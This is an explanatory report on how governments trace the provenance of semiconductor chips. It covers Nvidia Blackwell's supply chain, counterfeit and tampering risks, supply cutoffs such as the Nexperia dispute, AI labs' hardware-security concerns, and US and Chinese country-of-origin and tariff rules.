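# Hardware provenance as a national-security requirement: how governments trace where chips come from and where they go

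## What a chip's provenance is

A chip's provenance is the record of who designed, made, packaged, owned and handled it, from its first design to its current location. Governments increasingly want that record, mostly for national-security reasons. The United States has gone furthest, with purchasing bans, executive orders and export rules that each require someone to know part of a chip's history. China and Europe have some comparable rules.

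The usual official definition of provenance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Its glossary entry *provenance* defines the term as the "chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a system or one of its parts, and it can also include the people and processes involved. Country of origin, by contrast, is only the one country that a particular law assigns to a product, and two laws can assign different countries to the same chip.

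### One chip's route from design to data centre

Blackwell, a family of graphics processing units (GPUs) from the Californian company Nvidia, shows how long a chip's history can get. Most large AI models train and run on GPUs.

Designing a chip does not require a factory. Engineers lay out the circuit in specialist software and send the finished files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share at 51% of world chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuit blocks. More than one company can have a claim to be a chip's designer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI chip supply, counts Google and Amazon as the designers of their own AI chips, but Broadcom has long been Google's partner on its chips, and Marvell and Alchip support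 Amazon's design team.

The foundry then prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the circuit, called dies. Nvidia's foundry for Blackwell is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which has plants in Taiwan and near Phoenix, Arizona. The Arizona plant made its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025 and has since moved to volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Fabrication in the United States remains an exception, with 10% of the world's total against 17% each for Japan and South Korea, according to Evertiq.

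A bare die cannot be used until it is packaged. Packaging means cutting the wafer into dies, mounting them on a base that connects them to external circuits, then sealing and testing them. Many chip companies hire specialist contractors, called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), to do this. Amkor of the United States and SPIL of Taiwan are two of the larger ones.

Packaging an AI chip is complicated. According to Tom's Hardware, a Blackwell data-centre GPU joins two very large dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a slice of silicon that wires them together. TSMC does this work only in Taiwan, so a die from Arizona travels about 7,000 miles for packaging. The memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea, or from plants in Taiwan and Japan owned by the American company Micron. The substrates beneath the interposers come mostly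 from Japan and Taiwan. A finished Blackwell can therefore contain American-made logic dies, Korean memory and a Japanese substrate, all assembled in Taiwan.

This doesn't fit well with how companies talk about American chips. In 2025 Nvidia announced factories that would produce its AI supercomputers "entirely in the U.S." The wafers and final assembly can meet that description, but the packaging and memory cannot yet. Amkor plans to begin production at its Arizona packaging site in early 2028, and SK hynix is aiming for the second half of 2028 at its Indiana site. Tom's Hardware concludes that no fully domestic route will exist during the Blackwell family's lifetime. This forecast rests on the companies' own dates, and new factories seldom open early.

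The packaged chip next goes onto a circuit board beside other processors, memory, power regulators and connectors. Much of this work happens in Asia, though some has moved. Wistron, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, opened a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, on 21 July 2026 to build boards for Nvidia's GB300, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the contents of a single GB300 system at "one-and-a-half million parts", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips*. A record of the main GPU covers only one line of the bill of materials, the list of all those parts.

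Other companies, or other divisions of the same ones, build the boards into servers and racks. Nvidia lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec among its Taiwanese manufacturing and systems partners. Dell, HPE and Super Micro of the United States, Lenovo of China and Gigabyte of Taiwan sell servers under their own names. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 economics paper on AI investment and production, describes the segment of this chain with many components as much more difficult to trace, with work spread across Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

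The server can then pass through several owners before it reaches a data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips are sold. Some customers buy from Nvidia and some from a server builder. Others go through one of a few big distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics, which usually sell through smaller resellers around the world. After a buyer installs the server, the chip's history can continue, because an owner can resell the chip, move it to another country or connect it to a larger cluster.

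### The makers that recur

Five manufacturers come up repeatedly in the rules: TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

TSMC is by far the largest foundry, with an estimated 75% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 6%. SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation of Shanghai, had 5% and record quarterly revenue, which Counterpoint attributes to strong local demand and orders moving from abroad.

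Samsung is much stronger in memory. The two main types are DRAM, working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and NAND flash, which stores files. Samsung took 38% of world DRAM revenue in the same quarter, ahead of SK hynix with 29% and Micron with 21%, according to 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, on the Korean news site iNews24.

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), founded in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016 with the help of government money, ranked fourth with 9%, up from 5% a year earlier. Its counterpart in NAND flash, YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), ranked third in the world by shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Memory chips are close to a commodity, and a board maker can swap one company's for another's when prices move, so a buyer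 who never chose CXMT or YMTC may still own some of their chips.

Neither company makes HBM in volume yet, nor does any other Chinese manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, nonetheless ships HBM of its own design and does not say who makes it. This leaves a clear gap in the memory's provenance, because the factory's name is not public.

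A company's nationality is also a poor guide to where its plants are. TSMC is Taiwanese but also makes wafers in Arizona. Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean but run some of their biggest memory plants in China. A rule that names companies will therefore cover different chips than a rule that names countries.

### Three questions in one word

Asking about a chip's provenance can mean asking who made it and where, whether anyone has altered it since, or where it is now. NIST's guidance separates these questions to some extent. Its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems includes one on provenance, SR-4. The control's text, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, begins with the point that every component "has a point of origin and may be changed throughout its existence." Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance* lists the control's subdivisions,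 which include "Identity", "Track and Trace" and "Validate as Genuine and Not Altered".

A chip's maker is fixed once the wafer has left the factory, though a buyer may struggle to discover who it was. The chip's condition and location can change at any time afterwards, so information about them that was true at delivery may be false a month later.

Purchasing rules mostly depend on who made the chip. In December 2022, Congress voted to stop federal agencies from buying products that contain certain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. Such a ban excludes a flawless CXMT chip but not a TSMC chip that somebody has tampered with. Some other rules depend on where the chip was made, and each must specify which stage of the Blackwell journey counts.

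Engineers check whether a chip is genuine and unaltered. For example, it may be an old chip with a new label, or someone may have replaced its firmware (the built-in software that starts a device) in the supply chain. Paperwork is weak evidence here because it describes the chip that left the factory, which may have been swapped or altered since. Engineers therefore look for evidence in the chip itself, such as physical markings or a cryptographically signed statement from the device.

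Export controls mainly concern where a chip is now and who is using it. A US company may lawfully sell an AI chip to a customer in one country, and the buyer may then break the law by passing it to a customer in another. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's summary of its position, "the law follows the goods", which means that the restrictions bind foreign resellers too. They also point out that an inspector needs a list of which chips ought to be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. Establishing where a chip is therefore depends on someone having recorded its identity much earlier.

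In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the real servers were already gone, and the conspirators set out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. If the allegations are true, the inspectors could not establish where the servers were without first checking whether the machines in front of them were real.

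### What a statute, an order and a rule can each do

US requirements on provenance come in several legal forms, and the form decides whom a requirement binds and how easily somebody can undo it.

A statute is an act of Congress that binds whomever it names until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress usually leaves the details to an agency, which may not go beyond the power that a statute or, in some cases, the President has given it (Office of the Federal Register, *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*, 2013).

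An executive order is a written directive from the President. It has legal force only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, an introduction for Congress's research service). A later President can generally revoke it, and Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on delegated power. Many orders instruct government departments. Such an order affects a chip supplier when a department turns it into a rule or a contract clause, which may take months or may not happen.

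A proposed rule is a draft with no legal force. The agency publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invites comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. The agency may then revise the draft, abandon it or issue a final rule. A final rule has the force of law, generally starting at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a rule with large economic effects.

An interim final rule normally takes effect as soon as the agency publishes it. The agency takes comments afterwards and may then amend the rule, but companies must obey it in full in the meantime. To skip the usual proposal stage, an agency usually has to show "good cause", such as an emergency. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that for 116 major interim final rules from 2013 to January 2025, agencies claimed good cause for 71% and asked for comments on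 99%. The general law on rulemaking also exempts rules on military or foreign affairs and rules on government contracts from the comment requirement. Both exemptions are relevant to chips, although a separate procurement statute restores public comment for most significant purchasing rules.

Several US agencies write the rules and guidance on chip provenance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces export controls. The Department of War (the name US orders of 2026 use for the Department of Defense), the General Services Administration and NASA jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for government purchases. Customs and Border Protection issues rulings on the origin of imports, and the Federal Communications Commission decides which telecoms equipment may go on the US market. NIST is a standards body, and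 many of the other agencies borrow its definition of provenance. Its guidance binds a private company only when a law, rule or contract requires the company to follow it.

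## Why governments and AI labs worry about where chips come from

Officials often give several reasons at once for wanting to know a chip's history. Four of these reasons are separate dangers, and each should leave different evidence for investigators to find.

- Somebody may alter a part so that it spies on its user or fails on command. Inspectors who take equipment apart should then sometimes find a component that the design does not account for.
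- A dealer may sell a fake or worn-out part as new. Buyers should then find relabelled parts in their stock, and some of those parts should break early.
- A foreign government may stop the supply. Factories that need the chips should then halt soon after a political dispute, although the chips themselves work perfectly well.
- Purchases may build up a rival country's chip industry. The makers should then owe a noticeable part of their growth to foreign buyers, and some of the benefit should reach the rival's armed forces.

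Counterfeiting has the most evidence behind it.

### Counterfeit and recycled parts

GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) uses "counterfeit" for parts whose sellers misrepresent their "identity or pedigree", including real chips that dealers have pulled off scrapped circuit boards and relabelled as new. GAO's investigators found suspect military-grade parts on internet purchasing platforms.

The main public count comes from a year-long inquiry by the US Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), which reported about 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeit parts in the defence supply chain. The cases involved more than a million parts from more than 650 companies. Committee staff traced well over 100 of the cases back through earlier sellers and found that more than 70% of the parts in those cases came from China. Britain and Canada were the next largest sources, but some dealers there were reselling Chinese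 parts. According to the US Air Force, one Shenzhen dealer, Hong Dark Electronic Trade, supplied about 84,000 suspect parts, some of which ended up in collision-avoidance systems intended for military aircraft.

The origin of parts can get lost as they are resold. One batch for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter, used in filters that protect equipment from electromagnetic interference, began with a company in Shenzhen. It changed hands five times before a subcontractor of Raytheon, the defence manufacturer, bought it. Neither Raytheon nor the Department of Defense knew about the Shenzhen company until the committee investigated.

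Testing did not always catch counterfeits. A Chinese supplier chose 18 memory chips and sent them for testing to the US distributor that served L-3 Communications, another defence contractor. All 18 passed as authentic, and the supplier then sold the distributor more than ten thousand chips, which the committee identified as counterfeit. L-3's procedures at the time did not require further independent testing.

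The committee's figures count "suspect" parts, and its account of the consequences is mostly conditional. For example, if the suspect devices in the mission computers of THAAD, a missile-defence system, had failed, the missile would probably have failed too. The committee showed that fakes were common in military equipment, but it gave much less evidence of how often they failed in service. The true number of cases may well have been higher, because companies and agencies filed only 271 reports with the government's shared database of faulty parts in 2009 and 2010 combined. The inquiry is also more than fourteen years old, so it cannot show today's rate.

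Provenance would reduce this danger the most of the four. A buyer who insists on an unbroken record back to the original manufacturer would refuse the helicopter parts, since nobody in the chain could produce one. The record has to cover the parts actually delivered, though, because papers for 18 good samples don't show whether the ten thousand chips that follow are good. A data centre that buys new GPUs from Nvidia or a large server builder probably runs less of this risk than an air force that needs spares for a thirty-year-old aircraft, because the manufacturer may have stopped making the old part, leaving only independent dealers with stock.

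### Parts altered to spy or fail

The best-known claim about a doctored computer part is also one of the most disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to the motherboards (main circuit boards) of servers from Supermicro, an American company. According to Tech Monitor's summary that day, Bloomberg said compromised hardware had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 sources, six of them current and former senior national security officials.

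Apple, Amazon, Supermicro and the Chinese government all denied Bloomberg's hardware hacking story. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same position, according to Dark Reading's *Bloomberg Hardware Hacking Story Faces Fierce Backlash From Apple & DHS*. Apple also wrote to Congress and offered evidence against the story. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an audit had found no malicious components on its boards (Fleishman 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). Supermicro hired the auditor, so the result carries less weight than a government finding would.

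In February 2021, Bloomberg published more detail about alleged secret investigations of Supermicro. Supermicro (2021) replied by quoting the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, which said it could not confirm that the new incident "ever occurred". The company also quoted Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence in 2018, who had seen "no evidence" of tampering with its products. Fortune (2021) credited Bloomberg with supporting the story better than before, but also quoted the security researcher Matt Tait, who objected that third- and fourth-hand sources could not support so large a claim against such blunt denials.

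Nobody has publicly shown one of the altered boards. The story could still be true, since an intelligence service might keep such a discovery secret, and an agency that cannot confirm an event has not ruled it out. But if the story is true, the boards were in almost 30 companies, and eight years is a long time for none to surface.

A similar story about solar equipment had more evidence, because somebody took the equipment apart and recorded what they found. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and their makers build in remote access for updates and maintenance. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article reprinted by TechCentral, that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of the report's two unnamed sources said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented cellular radios.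 The fear was that a hidden radio could bypass a utility's firewall and let somebody switch off many inverters at once. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

Members of the House of Representatives still cited the Reuters article as support in a December 2025 letter asking the Commerce Department to act against Chinese inverters (Office of Rep. Fulcher, 2025).

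The Energy Department's own inspection reached a different result a month later. Groom, reporting for Reuters in February 2026, saw the department's analysis, dated 20 January. Government laboratories had examined about 30 inverters and found two that differed from their official documentation. They judged both differences "non-malicious and non-intentional" and found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless equipment. The department did not publish the analysis, but pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) describes the same results. Thirty inverters is a small sample of a very large market, but this is the only count available, and it is evidence against the alarming reading of the 2025 report.

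In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission nevertheless added foreign inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, and it narrowed the entry in August (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The FCC (2026) quoted two reasons, dependence on foreign supply and the remote connection that inverters have by design. The quoted passages do not mention hidden devices. These reasons make a better argument than the one about secret radios. The danger is also different, because a manufacturer that already has documented remote access to a device does not need to hide another way in.

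Tampering with hardware does happen. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged his country's part in the attack. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that another firm had made them under licence. A buyer who had asked who made them, and who owned that firm, might have become suspicious. There is less public evidence of tampering with chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tight restrictions on Chinese chips, argues that backdoors "buried in the silicon itself" are possible and that Chinese law can force companies to help the intelligence services. But it gives no example of a backdoor found in a chip from the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT or YMTC.

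Provenance partly protects against tampering. It lets a buyer avoid makers that a hostile government can command, and a record of each owner narrows the period in which someone could have altered the hardware. But it cannot detect an alteration that nobody recorded, and it does not protect against accidental flaws. Meltdown and Spectre, disclosed in 2018, let a program read memory it should not have been able to reach. The affected processors were genuine products from Intel and other established companies, so a perfect record of their origin would not have helped. Attackers can also get in without the manufacturer's help. In December 2025, they struck energy sites in Poland through remote access, without using anything the maker had planted. That case bears on the argument over inverter bans described in *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters* (Norman, 2026).

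### A supply that a government can cut off

Governments stop exports openly, so there is less to dispute. The clearest recent case involved cheap chips with no espionage value.

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes large numbers of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government reserves for exceptional cases. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe, while normal production continued. The minister cited serious failures in how the company was run. The state later said it had wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China, according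 to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

China responded by blocking exports from the plant in Dongguan where Nexperia packages its chips. Carmakers soon ran short. Honda's factory in Celaya, Mexico, stopped production on 28 October, according to Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*. Honda's chief financial officer, Eiji Fujimura, told investors that the company would lose 110,000 vehicles in North America to the shortage, WardsAuto reported. According to Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025), Honda estimated the damage at 150 billion yen, the same amount it cut from its operating profit forecast, which fell from 700 billion yen to 550 billion.

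By early November China had allowed the exports to resume, so the block lasted less than six weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, which its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents as a constructive step after talks with Beijing. Nexperia has not recovered. A Dutch court has taken control of the company away from Wingtech, and its Dutch and Chinese parts now operate separately. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and its founder for damages, which Wingtech puts at $2 billion. That month the court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, which gives the Chinese side, reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has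 no effect in China.

The Dutch government acted first, so the Nexperia case shows how a government may retaliate, not that one will cut off chips without provocation. China's power came from the packaging plant, so a buyer who knew only that Nexperia had its headquarters in the Netherlands would have missed the weak point.

Taiwan is a much larger concentration, and it affects AI directly. The island is usually said to make about 92% of the world's leading-edge chips. That figure comes from a 2021 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, which measured 2019 factory capacity for processes below 10 nanometres (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller means newer). A 2024 study for the same association put Taiwan's share at 69% in 2022 and projected 47% by 2032 as new plants opened elsewhere. Neither study measured Taiwan's share in 2026. TSMC's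 Arizona plant has since started up, but its Blackwell dies still go to Taiwan for packaging.

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade or war would interrupt far more than six weeks of car part supplies. No such interruption has happened. The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is well documented, but any estimate of how likely a cutoff is, or how long it would last, depends on judgement about Chinese intentions.

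Tracing parts would help a company discover its exposure in advance. A carmaker with a record of every packaging site could have seen the Dongguan problem before October 2025 and stored more chips or approved a second supplier. Tracing would not solve the dependence on Taiwan, because everybody already knows where those chips come from and hardly anyone else can make them. A rule against Chinese components would not reduce that dependence either, because it would allow TSMC chips made in Taiwan.

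### Purchases that strengthen a rival

A government may still object to a chip that is genuine, free of defects and delivered on time if buying it funds a company that supplies a rival's military. In its comments on the proposed federal ban on chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that federal purchases help the three companies gain market share in the United States, and that the companies supply the Chinese military and its contractors.

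The military ties are partly documented. According to the group, SMIC is an important supplier to CETC Electronic Equipment Group, part of a state-owned business that designs radar and other defence technology, and CXMT advertises products in China as "military-grade". The US Defense Department put YMTC on its list of Chinese military companies in 2024, and YMTC has challenged the listing in court. Several of the other claims rest on reports by private consultancies, which are harder to check.

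The group also cites a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that Chinese companies will make nearly 40% of the world's older-generation chips within a decade, and it accuses Chinese firms of selling below cost to drive out competitors. If this is right, buying cheap Chinese chips today would create the kind of dependence that hurt Honda.

The argument is weakest on revenue, because the group doesn't say how much the three companies earn from products that US agencies buy, and the amount may be small. Counterpoint Research found that SMIC's recent growth came partly from demand inside China, and memory makers sell into a world market where the US government is one of many customers. A purchasing ban could still matter if contractors stopped using the chips in all their products, including those for private customers. That is the hope behind the rule, but no one can measure this yet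 because the ban has not taken effect.

A policy of withholding money from CXMT works only if buyers know who made their memory chips, because nobody can tell from a chip's performance whether CXMT made it.

### The AI labs' own reasons

Companies that train large AI models have a particular reason to fear doctored hardware. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, including attacks through the supply chain. It also defines five levels of security, which labs have since used as a yardstick. They range from level 1, at which a lab can stop amateurs, to level 5, at which it could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

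Hardware provenance matters mainly at the upper end of this scale. Tampering with a chip before delivery takes money, skill and access to a factory or a shipment, and criminals have easier options, such as stealing a password. RAND's researchers also recommended confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while it works on them. This protection depends on the processor being genuine.

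In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* similarly asked the hardware industry for GPUs that could prove their identity and integrity cryptographically, so that model weights would stay encrypted until they reached a chip that had passed the check. Google DeepMind has matched the security levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* to RAND's scale. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard aimed to stop most thieves but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which are the attackers most able to plant an altered chip.

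Nobody has publicly documented a theft of model weights through compromised hardware. As with the Supermicro boards, the labs' concern rests on what a capable state could do. Tracing chips is a reasonable precaution given the value of the weights, but a lab that bought only fully traced chips would still be vulnerable to dishonest employees, software flaws and stolen credentials, which are easier routes for an attacker.

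AI labs also worry about supply, for commercial as well as national reasons. Early in 2026, OpenAI asked manufacturers for proposals to make more components in the United States, including data centre equipment, and presented the request as a way to strengthen the American AI supply chain. American factories can make most of what a data centre needs besides chips, such as racks, cooling and power equipment, if someone funds them. GPUs are harder to source domestically as long as they are packaged in Taiwan.

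## How the law decides a chip's country of origin

A chip has no obvious country of origin. Several countries help make a Blackwell GPU, for example, and nothing in the engineering makes one stage of production decisive. Officials have to choose which stage determines origin, and their choice depends on whether they want to collect a duty, label a product or keep a rival's parts out of government computers.

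Answers about country of origin can differ widely, even for one server. A US company designed the server's AI chips. TSMC made the dies in Taiwan and packaged them there with South Korean memory. A factory in Mexico then installed the packaged chips in the server for an American customer.

### The US customs test

When goods have passed through several countries, US customs normally assigns them to the last country where work turned them into an article with a new "name, character or use", a change called substantial transformation. The test goes back to a 1940 court case about imported brush handles. Officials use it for the origin label on most imports and for Section 301 duties, the extra tariffs the United States charges on many Chinese goods. They decide case by case, looking at where the parts came from and how much each country's work changed them.

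U.S. customs has changed its position on which stage of production determines a chip's country of origin. In 1980 it decided that packaging transformed a chip, because a bare die was "of no functional use" until it was wired and sealed. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of origin marking requirements for integrated circuits* (1990) applied that view to Sharp, which planned to send Japanese wafers to plants in South Korea, Hong Kong and the United States. Each finished chip would be a product of the country where it was packaged.

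In *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024), U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that analog chips from 3PEAK, a Chinese company, were Japanese or Taiwanese, depending on where the foundry made the wafers. 3PEAK designs the chips in China, and contractors there cut, wire, seal and test them. The agency considered this packaging only "minor processing" because every die could already do its job when it left the foundry. The Chinese design work made no difference. The chips were therefore not subject to the Section 301 duty, which the ruling gives as 25%.

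Later rulings take the same approach. *The country of origin of an integrated circuit* (2025) concerned an Analog Devices chip made from Taiwanese wafers and packaged in the Philippines, and customs ruled that it originated in Taiwan. In *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits*, customs assigned each processor to the country its wafer came from, either the United States or Taiwan.

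Customs says that its principle has not changed, because origin has always been the place where the circuit starts to function, and modern wafer processing does more to make it function. That explanation is a little too simple, since a die in 1980 also carried its circuit before anyone attached wires to it, and a modern die still needs a package. The 1980 decision does not describe the wafer stage, as Customs noted in the 2024 ruling, so nobody can compare the two properly. Most of these chips also had far simpler packaging than an AI GPU. A company that shipped Taiwanese dies to another country and joined them there to eight stacks of Korean memory would have a better argument than 3PEAK's contractors that the packaging had created something new.

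The country of origin of boards and servers is harder to predict. U.S. Customs and Border Protection has ruled that soldering a processor and other parts onto a motherboard in the Philippines made the board Philippine and the processor part of a new article. One importer has argued to the agency that a graphics card soldered in China should count as Taiwanese because its GPU was the dominant component. Federal buyers face the same question under the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which generally limits larger purchases to American goods and goods from approved trading partners. In a ruling under that act, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) decided that a display adapter was Taiwanese because its circuit board came from Taiwan.

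Simple assembly usually does not change a product's country of origin. In 2016 the Court of International Trade considered a flashlight that Energizer assembled in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts. The court noted that judges rarely find a transformation when assembly does not physically change the parts and each part already has a fixed use. Customs officials have often relied on the fixed-use point since then, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2023). But in *Cyber Power Systems*, decided in 2023, the same court acknowledged that the test was difficult to apply and rejected looking only at whether a product's critical component had changed.

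For the example server, the case for Mexican origin is strong if workers in the Mexican factory solder the AI chips and hundreds of other parts onto boards, and weaker if they slide finished Taiwanese trays into a rack. Companies want to settle this in advance. In March 2026 a Texas subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron asked U.S. customs about the origin of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four GPUs each. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* describes the request, which also covered the rack's eligibility under that trade agreement, the USMCA.

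The USMCA has its own rules of origin, often based on whether work in North America moves a product into a different tariff category. The same shipment can therefore have different origins under different legal tests. In 2018, customs treated electric motors assembled in Mexico from Chinese parts as Mexican for the label but Chinese for the Section 301 duty.

### China's notice of April 2025

China also treats the location of the wafer plant as a chip's origin. In April 2025, as China and the United States raised tariffs on each other, China's extra duty on American goods reached 125%, and Chinese importers urgently needed to know which chips counted as American. On 11 April the China Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, advised them to declare the wafer plant's location as the origin, whether or not the chip was already packaged.

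The association based this on a Chinese customs rule under which origin changes when processing moves a product to a different four-digit heading of the tariff schedule. Building circuits on a blank silicon wafer moves it to a different heading, but packaging a bare die does not, so packaging cannot change a chip's origin. This rule is more mechanical than the American test, and importers can usually apply it without asking for a ruling. The notice was only an industry body's advice, but it described how importers should fill in an official form.

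American chip designers benefited from the rule. An Nvidia or Qualcomm chip from TSMC's plants in Taiwan did not count as American, while a chip from an Intel or Texas Instruments plant in the United States did, even if a contractor in Malaysia had packaged it. The rule also penalised moving production to Arizona, which Washington was encouraging, because China would have charged the full duty on a TSMC die made there. China and the United States cut these tariffs sharply in a truce the following month.

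### Tests that leave country out

Some laws look at the company instead of the chip's country of origin. The US purchasing ban names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, so it would cover their chips wherever they were made. A 2026 executive order on defence supply chains also takes foreign ownership into account. A government might prefer this approach because of cases like 3PEAK's chips. A customs form can truthfully list their origin as Taiwan, although a Chinese company designed them and Chinese contractors were the last to handle them before export.

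Under the US foreign direct product rules, a chip made abroad can also fall under American export law because the plant that made it used certain US software, technology or equipment. Advanced foundries everywhere rely on such tools, so an AI chip from Taiwan can need a US licence to be shipped to a third country even if it has never been in the United States.

The designer's nationality now matters too. A BIS interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips, unless the designer has an approved or authorised status. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered outside a listed group of countries, which excludes Israel, cannot be "authorised". An Israeli company's chip might therefore need a licence when an American company's chip does not,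 even though both could come off the same TSMC line with the same customs origin.

### The chip tariff that depends on use

In January 2026 the United States put a tariff on some AI chips regardless of their origin, although the stated reason was dependence on foreign factories. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported in December 2025 that chip imports posed such a threat, and President Trump agreed in a proclamation on 14 January. According to the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs, so a supply disruption could strain both industry and the armed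 forces.

Lutnick recommended a narrow tariff at once, then negotiations, then much broader tariffs with relief for companies that invest in American production. The narrow tariff is 25% of the product's value and began on 15 January. It applies to semiconductor articles "of all countries" that fall under three tariff subheadings and contain a chip in one of two performance bands:

| Band | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
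|---|---|---|
| Lower | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Upper | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Total processing performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from the generation before Blackwell, can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of roughly 15,800. With that score and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, it falls inside the lower band, so the tariff applies to it. Blackwell data-centre GPUs are faster, but their bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second puts them outside both bands, so the tariff doesn't cover them.

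An importer owes no duty even on an H200 if the chip is for an exempt use. The exempt uses are US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.

The chips still subject to the duty are mostly on their way to another country. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a duty on goods not for use in the United States. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), notes that customs collects the duty when chips enter the country, even if their final buyers are Chinese. The President announced it a day after BIS eased the licensing of H200 sales to China, and the firm thinks it was probably a condition of those sales. The proclamation rules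 out the refunds that exporters can often claim on goods they import and then ship abroad.

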